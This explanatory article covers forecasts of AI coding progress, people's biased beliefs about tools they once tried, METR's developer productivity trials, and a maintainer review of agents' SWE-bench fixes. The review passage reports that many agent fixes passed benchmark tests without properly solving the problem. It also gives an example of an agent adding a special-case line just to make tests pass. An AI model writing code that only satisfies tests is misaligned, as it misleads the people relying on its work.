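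The researchers compared this method with five others on 38 existing models. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones. This method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing the rating with a combined score from several benchmarks cut the error to 8.2 points, but not all frontier models had the necessary scores. None of the benchmarks in this check involved agents.

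The paper makes separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best known harnesses. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | AI Digest median, end of 2025 | Formula, January 2026, plain harness | Formula, January 2026, best harness | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
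| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | | 1.13 |

With the best harnesses, the formula gave nearly the same forecasts as the survey, with nearly the same errors. It did much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, but a model passed that score about a year earlier. The plain-harness forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too low. The very simple mini-SWE-agent reached 65% in July 2025, half a year before the date forecast for 54%.

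The method relied on the past relationship between date, rating and score, which came mostly from models that predated reasoning models. The paper warns that reasoning models could make its forecasts too low, and they are probably the best explanation for the low forecasts on three of the five figures in the table. Survey respondents could take o3 into account, which may be why their RE-Bench forecasts were more accurate.

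One of the formula's dates was very accurate. It predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and Mythos Preview passed that level by April. But the 95% interval for the date was almost two years wide, from October 2025 to September 2027. The same curve was also six points too high for January, because the best score later jumped 13 points with a single model.

### From too high to too low

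In early 2026 the errors changed direction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Two of its forecasters had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both are still longer than the 3.6 months Faisal reports for November.

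Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another kind of underestimate. Its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated about 20 times and thought well over 100 times was plausible. A forecaster can evidently predict the pace of progress correctly on one set of tasks and still be far off on similar ones.

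Extrapolations have been much too high for the work that AI companies' own staff give to AI. Naam found that the time horizons at 80% success in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap matters to anyone who used the scenario to guess what an agent would do in an ordinary job, but it is not a fair test of the scenario's coding forecast, which continued a trend in well-defined tasks.

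### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the record would have reached somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently.

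Two weeks later, part of this reasoning was out of date. METR (2026) released its revised set of tasks, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. About 13 months separate the release of Opus 4.5 from the end of 2026, which is long enough for that change to matter:

| Doubling time | Projected record, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the original long-run estimate | 17 hours |
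| 165 days | 25 hours |
| 131 days | 39 hours |

A forecaster who had extended the revised trend at the end of January would have predicted about 39 hours, close to what METR found in November.

On February 20 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, and in early March it corrected a statistical mistake in its figures. The corrected estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a very wide confidence interval. Cotra's median forecast in January was 2.3 doublings over the whole year. The record had already doubled 1.3 times in under three months, so the forecast left one doubling for the remaining ten months.

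On March 5 Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. She relied partly on reports of agents completing very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, and she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. That is faster than the 131-day trend but much slower than the growth between the two versions of Opus.

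The November measurement, about 40 hours, falls between her two forecasts. It is 1.7 times her January median, while her revised forecast is 2.5 times the measurement, so the January forecast was closer in ratio terms. She was right to raise it, but she may have raised it too far in response to one very uncertain measurement, much as the FrontierMath forecasts had shifted too far in response to o3.

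The comparison is still provisional, partly because models released late in the year could set a higher record and because METR changed its tasks again before the November update. If the human completion times are consistently off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be between 17 and 92 hours. That range includes the January median and nearly reaches the revised median.

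Neither forecast was about work that depends on judgement, so even a correct forecast of the time horizon would not have shown whether models could do it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a check that doesn't rely on METR's tasks. In January Cotra predicted that the best score would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. By November 11 it had reached 174, five points above her forecast, which is about four months of progress at the pace she assumed. Even allowing for small revisions to the index, this supports the view that her January forecasts were too low.

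She also predicted that the annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in December 2026, with a 60% chance of falling between $60 billion and $300 billion. That forecast can't be scored yet, and neither can the answers to the AI Digest's second survey, which covers 2026.

### How sure the forecasters were

Forecasters who give a range with each number can judge their uncertainty well even when the number is wrong. The AI Digest invited respondents to add 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but fewer than half gave usable ones.

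| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern about technology | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The intervals were slightly too wide for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, the two tests closest to everyday programming, and much too narrow for revenue. But each percentage depends on a single outcome that all respondents predicted. If revenue had been $20 billion, many more of the intervals would have contained it, and the same people would have looked well calibrated. Seven outcomes are too few to establish whether these forecasters are overconfident in general.

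The Metaculus tournament had more outcomes and shows overconfidence more clearly. Open Philanthropy's analysis found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges had been the right width, values between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as values below the 10th.

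Cotra's range for 2026 was probably also too narrow, because the measurements are so uncertain. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher who explained it had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the corresponding 60% interval spans a factor of about 2.8. Cotra's 60% range, from 15 to 40 hours, spans a factor of 2.7, so measurement error alone would account for all of it, leaving no room for uncertainty about growth. The problem is somewhat smaller in practice, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks and so share part of the error.

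Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty gives a much wider range. If there was a 60% chance that the doubling time was between 3.6 and 7 months, that alone would spread the forecast over a factor of 3.4 after 13 months. Adding the measurement error gives a 60% range from about 11 to 53 hours, with a median of 24. Even a good forecast for one year ahead therefore could not have ruled out either a long day's work or more than a week's.

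## Why does experience with an older version mislead?

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey started from a benchmark score that was a few weeks out of date, which lowered their forecasts. Programmers who judge coding tools by a trial from a year or two ago are starting from much older information. Even if they remember the trial accurately, they may draw three kinds of mistaken conclusion from it.

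The simplest mistake is to assume that AI agents are still only as capable as they used to be. Someone who saw an agent fail at a two-hour job in early 2025 may be right that agents couldn't do such jobs then, but that failure doesn't show that they still can't in December 2026.

People also take one product for the whole technology, as Henning did when he tried code completion and dismissed agents as well. David Chisnall, who writes low-level system software, makes a more careful case. He turned Copilot off after about a year because it took more of his time than it saved. He did not want to hear about better models because he thinks language models can't stop making things up, which is an objection to the technology and not just the product. But he also considered a remedy: making every suggestion pass the compiler's type check. He expected this to take at least ten times the computation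 and saw no good way to do it in a completion tool. Coding agents do use far more computation on each task, and they can compile the code and run its tests. The model can still call a function that doesn't exist, but that mistake is less likely to reach the programmer.

Finally, people confuse how good a tool is with how fast such tools are improving. They conclude that progress has stalled if the tool works poorly, or that it is fast if the tool impresses them. A single trial supports neither conclusion, because estimating a rate requires at least two measurements, ideally on the same tasks.

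### How quickly a trial goes out of date

METR's logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how much a tool's success rate can change in a year. Suppose a tool has a time horizon of 30 minutes, the user's tasks would take a person 2 hours, and the slope of the curve is 0.6. Two hours is two doublings of 30 minutes, so the tool succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × 2)), or about 23%. If the horizon then doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 5 hours after a year, and the success rate on the same tasks rises to 69%. If it doubles every 7 months instead, the success rate after a year is 46%.

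| Time since the trial | Horizon, 3.6-month doubling | Success on 2-hour tasks | Horizon, 7-month doubling | Success on 2-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 23% | 30 minutes | 23% |
| 6 months | 1.6 hours | 45% | 54 minutes | 33% |
| 1 year | 5 hours | 69% | 1.6 hours | 46% |
| 2 years | 51 hours | 94% | 5.4 hours | 70% |

On the faster path, the tool succeeds more often than not after about 7 months. On the slower path, this takes 14.

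How quickly a trial becomes outdated also depends on the user's tasks. Over the same year of 3.6-month doublings, success would rise from 83% to 97% on five-minute tasks and from 2% to 14% on 40-hour tasks. Both gains would be much smaller than the 46-point gain on two-hour tasks.

Success on real tasks may improve less than the table suggests. Naam found slower growth on work that OpenAI's staff assigned than METR's chart would predict. If 15% of the user's requests are impossible for any model, her success rate after a year on the faster path is 59% instead of 69%, and it can never exceed 85%.

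Users may not get the best model either. Someone whose free plan is six months behind the frontier would see 45% after a year. And because failures cluster, a user who retries only the task the tool once failed will tend to see less progress than average.

### Why disappointed users don't find out

Suppose 100 programmers each try a tool that succeeds on half of their tasks. About 50 see it fail on the first task, conclude that it doesn't work, and stop using it. The other 50 keep using it and learn that it works half the time. The group's average estimate is now 25%, although the tool never changed and nobody misremembered their experience.

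Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People who learn by repeating what worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones, as early coding tools were. The paper offers this as an alternative to explanations based on traits such as unwillingness to change. A programmer who avoids AI tools may therefore have learned in an ordinary way from too little experience.

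As a tool improves, users who gave up on it become more wrong about what it can do. If a disappointed user has a 10% chance of trying again each quarter, the chance that she still hasn't after two years is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. If 100 programmers had each tried the tool with the 30-minute horizon on one two-hour task, about 77 would have seen it fail. Two years later, about 33 of them would still be judging by that failure, even though current tools would succeed on 70% to 94% of such tasks.

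The 10% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the chance were 30% each quarter, only 6% of disappointed users would still rely on the first trial after two years.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* argues that the bias appears even when people only use an option less, rather than give it up, because they think it inferior. A disappointed programmer who gives an agent one task a month gathers evidence about twenty times more slowly than a colleague who gives it one every working day. If her estimate of the agent is too low, she will therefore take much longer to discover the error than he would if his were too high.

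A similar problem may affect how people treat machine advice in general. In a press release from the German science news service idw, Professor de Véricourt suggests that people may override algorithms not only out of distrust but also because they fail to learn how to use them well, partly for lack of opportunity.

Denrell and March point out that whatever protects people from rejecting a good option too early also makes them more likely to persist with a bad one. A programmer who gives every failed tool another month will waste many months on tools that really are bad.

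### Do people judge machines more harshly for mistakes?

A prejudice against machines would worsen the hot stove effect, though the effect can occur without one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, looked for such a prejudice in five studies with 2,367 people. In the first study, participants acted as admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

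The researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's results, their own, both or neither in 15 practice cases. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Other studies asked people to rank US states by airline passengers, or let them choose between the model and another person.

The model forecast better than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing human errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human forecaster.

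The size of this effect varied a good deal. Converted to a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible, it was 0.38 in Dietvorst and colleagues' first admissions study, 0.12 and 0.15 in their two airline studies, and 0.23 when the alternative was another person. The effect was smallest where the model's lead was largest. Among people who had seen the model do better, the correlations fall to between 0.09 and 0.29, and one of the four is no longer statistically significant. A later replication of the airline task found a clear effect, with 67% choosing the model without having seen any results and 47% choosing it after seeing both its errors and their own.

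Many people cite these experiments as evidence that people dislike algorithms, which is a different claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out this confusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's across a variety of estimates and forecasts. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people rated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. The raters did not systematically favor the human answers.

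People don't always become averse to an algorithm, even after it makes an error. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked people to forecast river levels over ten rounds. Two groups received identical advice, but one was told it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a human expert. The advice was very bad in the first round, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and good from then on. Right after the bad round, the two groups' reliance on the advice had changed by about the same amount. By the tenth round, reliance had grown more in the algorithm group, by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully).

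That estimate is imprecise because the study had only 87 participants. They saw new advice in every round whether or not they trusted it, so they couldn't miss the improvement, whereas a programmer who has uninstalled a coding tool doesn't see how later versions perform. Not seeing them may mislead the programmer more than the original bad experience does.

### Do people change their minds when a system improves?

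Evidence of improvement does seem to soften people's judgment. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers that were new to them, but unequally on familiar ones that had made errors. When people were shown that an adviser could learn, this offset the effect of familiarity.

Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*. In their second experiment, 195 people saw graphs of a candidate's performance in sales, law, logistics or tattoo design and rated on a ten-point scale whether they would recommend the candidate for the job. Half the participants judged humans and half judged AI systems. Some candidates had performed at a constant level, while others had started lower and improved to that level. People favored humans by about 0.8 points when performance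 was constant and by only 0.1 when it had improved. Across three experiments with 794 people, improvement reduced the preference for humans by 0.79 points (95% interval 0.29 to 1.28).

The final level was the same in both cases, so the participants were giving the AI credit for improving. That can be reasonable if they expect the trend to continue, but it can also lead people to overrate a product because it has been improving. The recommendations were also hypothetical, and no participant had to revise an opinion formed by wasting time with the tool.

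People who use an AI and get feedback on its answers often don't change their stated opinion of it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the rating did not change. On average, ratings changed about half as much as a standard statistical rule would recommend, but those that did change did so by almost the recommended amount.

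Biswas and colleagues warn against reading this as plain stubbornness, because people may round their answers or not bother to report a small change. The correct change is often small. For example, someone who rates an AI at 70%, with as much confidence as ten earlier observations would justify, should raise the rating to only 73% after a success and lower it to 64% after a failure.

Such caution makes sense for a tool that stays the same, but it becomes a mistake after the model behind a product changes, because the old observations describe a different tool. Suppose an agent succeeded at two of a user's first ten tasks, and a new version succeeds at five out of five. If she pools all 15 results, she gets a 47% success rate and may well decide that the agent isn't worth using. The five recent results are a small sample, but they are much better evidence about the new version.

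People can also be too ready to believe in an update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collected balls and avoided lava in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, software proposed a new version of the agent. Most participants saw the old and new versions side by side, with a warning that updates could make the agent worse, and could then accept or reject the new one. One group watched both versions on the board where they had just made corrections, while another watched them on a board chosen to make the difference in score as large as possible.

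When the new version was worse across a varied set of 18 boards, people chose correctly 42.0% of the time after seeing the familiar board, compared with 72.7% with the contrasting board. A grid game is very different from software development, and a programmer can't know in advance which task will best show the difference between two versions. But the result is a reason to compare old and new versions on several kinds of task, not just the one that went wrong last time.

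### When first impressions are too good

Early experience can also make a tool seem better than it is. Copilot once impressed Chisnall by writing a set of functions for controlling an Ethernet device from his description in a comment. The code looked right, but in the middle of it Copilot had swapped the commands for reading and writing, and he and a colleague needed over a day to find the mistake. If he had posted about Copilot on the afternoon it wrote those functions, he would have given a glowing report.

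The hot stove effect should correct such overestimates, because satisfied users keep using the tool and eventually encounter its failures, but only if they can recognize those failures. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser to the quality of its advice only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

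Programmers can judge AI output more easily than most people because they can often check it with a compiler or a test. But tests miss some errors, and the least experienced users are the least likely to notice them. Programmers also misjudge how much time AI tools save them, so feeling faster is poor evidence that they are faster.

The choice of task can have an even larger effect. People tend to try a new tool on something small, such as a short script or a toy game. On the curve used above, a tool with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at 83% of five-minute tasks and 23% of two-hour tasks. Someone who tests it on five-minute tasks and then buys it for two-hour tasks will be disappointed, and may conclude that the vendor has made the product worse.

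Demonstrations add another selection effect. If a vendor attempts a two-hour task ten times with that same tool, and the attempts are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one succeeds. The vendor can then show that success in a video without faking anything. Enthusiastic users unintentionally do something similar when they post their best result of the month.

Novelty probably helps as well. In the first week, a user may spend an hour rewording a request and not mind the time because the process is interesting, but by the third month it feels like a slow way to get a function written.

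### When to test again

A skeptic might object that if experience with older versions goes out of date, people have nothing left to go on except the claims of vendors, who always have a new model that is supposed to fix everything. One reader of the Hackaday review complained that "the answer is always 'use this thing that burns tokens faster'". The complaint is fair, because if people can excuse every failure by pointing to a newer version, no failure counts as evidence.

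But only the tool's success rate goes out of date quickly. A user who has tried a tool seriously also knows what her tasks look like, how long it takes to check the results, and how much harm a hidden mistake does. These things change slowly, and vendors don't know them. Losing two days of work, as Chisnall did, would be just as harmful with any other model. The user should therefore keep her tasks for testing newer versions and discard the old success rate.

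Public benchmarks are a weak substitute for trying a newer model. After readers criticized the Hackaday writer for judging AI by the small model Haiku 4.5, the writer compared its coding score (72%) with the leader's (nearly 84%) and decided that a better model would have made little difference. Yet the leader failed about 41% fewer tasks, and the benchmark's tasks were all in Python, which the writer doesn't use. The writer conceded that the question was hard to settle without a contest in Ada and microcontroller code, but kept the original verdict without holding one.

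A contest of that kind can be fairly simple:

1. Save about ten finished jobs of different kinds. For each, keep the original request, the code as it was beforehand, and a test that would catch a wrong result. Include some jobs that the tool did well, since an update can also make it worse.
2. Before running anything, work out the success rate at which the tool pays for itself. If handing over a job and checking the result takes one hour, and doing it by hand takes two, the tool saves time only if it succeeds more than half the time.
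3. Run the jobs, and record the date, model, harness and effort setting with the score.
4. If the score is too low, set a date for the next test. Test sooner if the product changes form, for example from completion to an agent.

Fixing the threshold in advance answers the skeptic's objection, because the tool can then clearly fail.

The logistic curve gives an estimate of how long to wait for a tool to improve. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. A tool that succeeded at two jobs out of ten has odds of 1 to 4, so its odds must quadruple for it to succeed half the time, which takes 2.3 doublings.

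| Successes out of ten | Doublings needed to reach 50% | Wait, 3.6-month doubling | Wait, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2 months | 5 months |

It usually makes sense to use the shorter wait, because testing too early wastes less time than testing too late. Suppose the user has five two-hour jobs a week and the tool now succeeds at 69% of them. With the tool, each job takes her 97 minutes on average, including the ones she has to redo by hand, which saves about 25 hours a quarter. If saved tests check the results automatically and each test job takes ten minutes of her time, a ten-job retest takes less than two hours. It is worth running if there is a 7% chance that the tool has improved that much. Without saved tests, each test job would take an hour, and the chance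 would have to be about 40%.

Ten jobs are enough to detect a large change. A tool with a true success rate of 23% would succeed on five or more of them only about 6% of the time, and a tool with a rate of 69% would succeed on fewer than five about as rarely. With a single job, the weaker tool would look good 23% of the time and the stronger one would look bad 31% of the time. Ten jobs can't separate 45% from 55%, but a tool in that range makes little difference to her working time.

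Anyone who doesn't want to calculate an interval can reasonably test twice a year at 2026's pace of improvement. The test is also useful for satisfied users, because jobs with known answers can expose errors they miss in daily use.

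## Which early findings against AI coding tools still hold?

Published studies go out of date for the same reason a user's own trial does, because each tested particular tools at a particular time. In a prominent trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. Other early findings concern code quality, or how little of a whole job an agent could complete. Some of these findings have gone out of date much faster than others.

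### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

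Each developer listed real bugs and requests to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no AI tools, including AI code completion. For every task, they submitted a pull request as usual, made the changes a reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had spent. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

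This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier studies. Field studies had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which can rise without more work getting done, for example if AI writes longer code or people split one change into several. METR's developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Laboratory experiments had used artificial tasks. In one that found a 56% speed-up, people wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code in the models' training data.

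| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

The interval nearly reaches zero, so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them the 20% to 40% of their time that everyone expected.

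The developers' mistaken estimate afterwards may matter for longer than the slowdown. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes by hand and takes 119 with AI. A developer who thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand. She recorded how long she worked, so her error is in the time she would have needed without AI, which she never observes and overestimates by about half.

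She did about half of her tasks without AI during the same months, but her impression was still wrong. An average difference of 19% is hard to notice when each person does only around 15 tasks, ranging from minutes to hours.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten. Many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting, so the researchers cautioned against concluding that AI was useless in other kinds of programming, or that later models, or better prompts and harnesses for the same models, would fail to speed up these same developers.

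Earlier research tended to find that generative AI helped less experienced workers most, so METR's participants, who had spent five years in the same code base, were among those it was least likely to help. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although METR gave them basic training.

### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers (METR, 2026). It has data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. A coin flip again decided whether developers could use AI on each task, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

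| Group | Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. The change between the trials is somewhat clearer. In the first, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the returning developers in the second, the ratio was 0.82, a drop of 31%. If we treat the two estimates as independent, a rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't, and they had also had more practice, so we can't credit the whole change to better tools.

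METR thinks both figures probably understate how much time AI saved, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. It could lose them at three points:

1. Anyone who joins must agree to do about half of her tasks without AI. A growing share of developers refused, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from it.
2. Those who join choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.
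3. After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do by hand. One finished none of them.

An invented example shows how large the effect of the first two can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and adds 10% to the time for the other five, so all ten take 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. Suppose she holds back three of the five tasks that AI helps with. The seven she submits take 13 hours with AI and 14 without, so the trial measures a saving of 7%. Suppose also that one developer in four saves half her time on every task and refuses to take part, while the rest are like the first developer. The true average saving is then 27.5%, almost four times the measured figure.

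The third loss can have a similar effect. If developers tend to abandon their slowest no-AI tasks, the ones they finish take less time on average, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them, which is open to doubt because their forecasts in the first trial were wrong by 43 percentage points on average. But they could have misjudged the average saving and still known which tasks had the largest savings. Some of the savings they described are also too large to be explained by an error of the size seen in 2025. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. If the 20-hour estimate were 50% too high, such a task would still take about 13 hours by hand, more than six times as long as with AI.

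Other problems in the second trial could push the result either way. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in the number of tests or amount of documentation. If the AI-assisted work was worse, part of the time saved would have to be spent later. Some also found their time hard to record because they worked on something else while an agent was running. For example, a developer might supervise three agents for an hour, on three tasks that would each take her 50 minutes by hand. AI appears to slow her down by 20% if she records an hour for each task, but to save her 60% of the time if she records 20 minutes for each.

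The refusals are better evidence of what people like than of how fast they work. One developer compared working without AI again to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another wanted to help but wrote "I really like using AI!" The first trial showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly, so a strong preference for AI doesn't prove that it saves time. The lower pay probably also made people less willing to spend hours on work they found tedious.

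METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI tools were probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It considered other designs, such as short, well-paid experiments in which everyone does the same task, or trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to be with or without AI. Its November 2026 pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did use a fixed task, but everyone in it used AI, so it can't replace the 19% slowdown measured in 2025.

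### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

The complaint that AI writes bad code is hard to check with software, because tests miss much of what makes code good or bad. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed fixes that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The fixes covered 95 issues and came from five models. The oldest was the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

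Of the 296 AI fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The remaining 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests reject good work. This seems to be rare on these three projects, since the maintainers would have accepted a failing fix on only one of 27 issues.

The maintainers reviewed each fix as a GitHub pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them not to insist on new tests, which helped the agents. It also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged.

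The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR treated 68% as the standard and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. Across the five models, 56% of the attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. The adjustment raises that 21% to a little over 30%, about 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would therefore have rejected about 63% of the fixes that passed the tests, or 45% after allowing for their strictness with human work, which METR calls "roughly half".

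The delivery-fee bug shows how a fix can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. An agent could add a line that sets the fee to zero when an order comes to exactly 50 dollars. Both tests would pass, because a 50-dollar order ships free and a 40-dollar order does not. A maintainer would still ask for "greater than" to be changed to "at least" instead, because the extra line would confuse whoever edits the code next. METR's maintainers would have labelled this a code quality problem. If no test covers the second copy of the rule, in the invoicing code, the customer may also get a wrong invoice. That would be a failure of core functionality, which they considered more serious.

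The kind of fault changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more fixes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The share accepted barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

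METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), which is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model when it came out, shrinks the difference to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

The study's set-up disadvantaged the agents in some ways. Each had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer usually gets to revise. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human fixes, which would raise the human rate and make the models look worse. METR does not claim that models are unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

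Lack of polish is only part of the explanation. Even when METR counted a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored only about half as well as the tests suggested, while about 85% of the human fixes passed. The jobs were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human version, and a reviewer has more to object to in a larger change.

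The result also makes the 2025 slowdown less surprising, as METR points out. The best models at the time of that trial could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If maintainers would accept only a little over half of those solutions, the models produced a mergeable solution for about one issue in four. Developers on demanding projects had to read every attempt to find the mergeable ones.

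### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The maintainers were judging short fixes for a stated problem. Programmers and researchers spend much of their day on work where they also have to decide what a good result would be. Epoch AI has tested whether models can do some of its own work of this kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about the same information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

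*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result. Hong's November test, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ended the same way.

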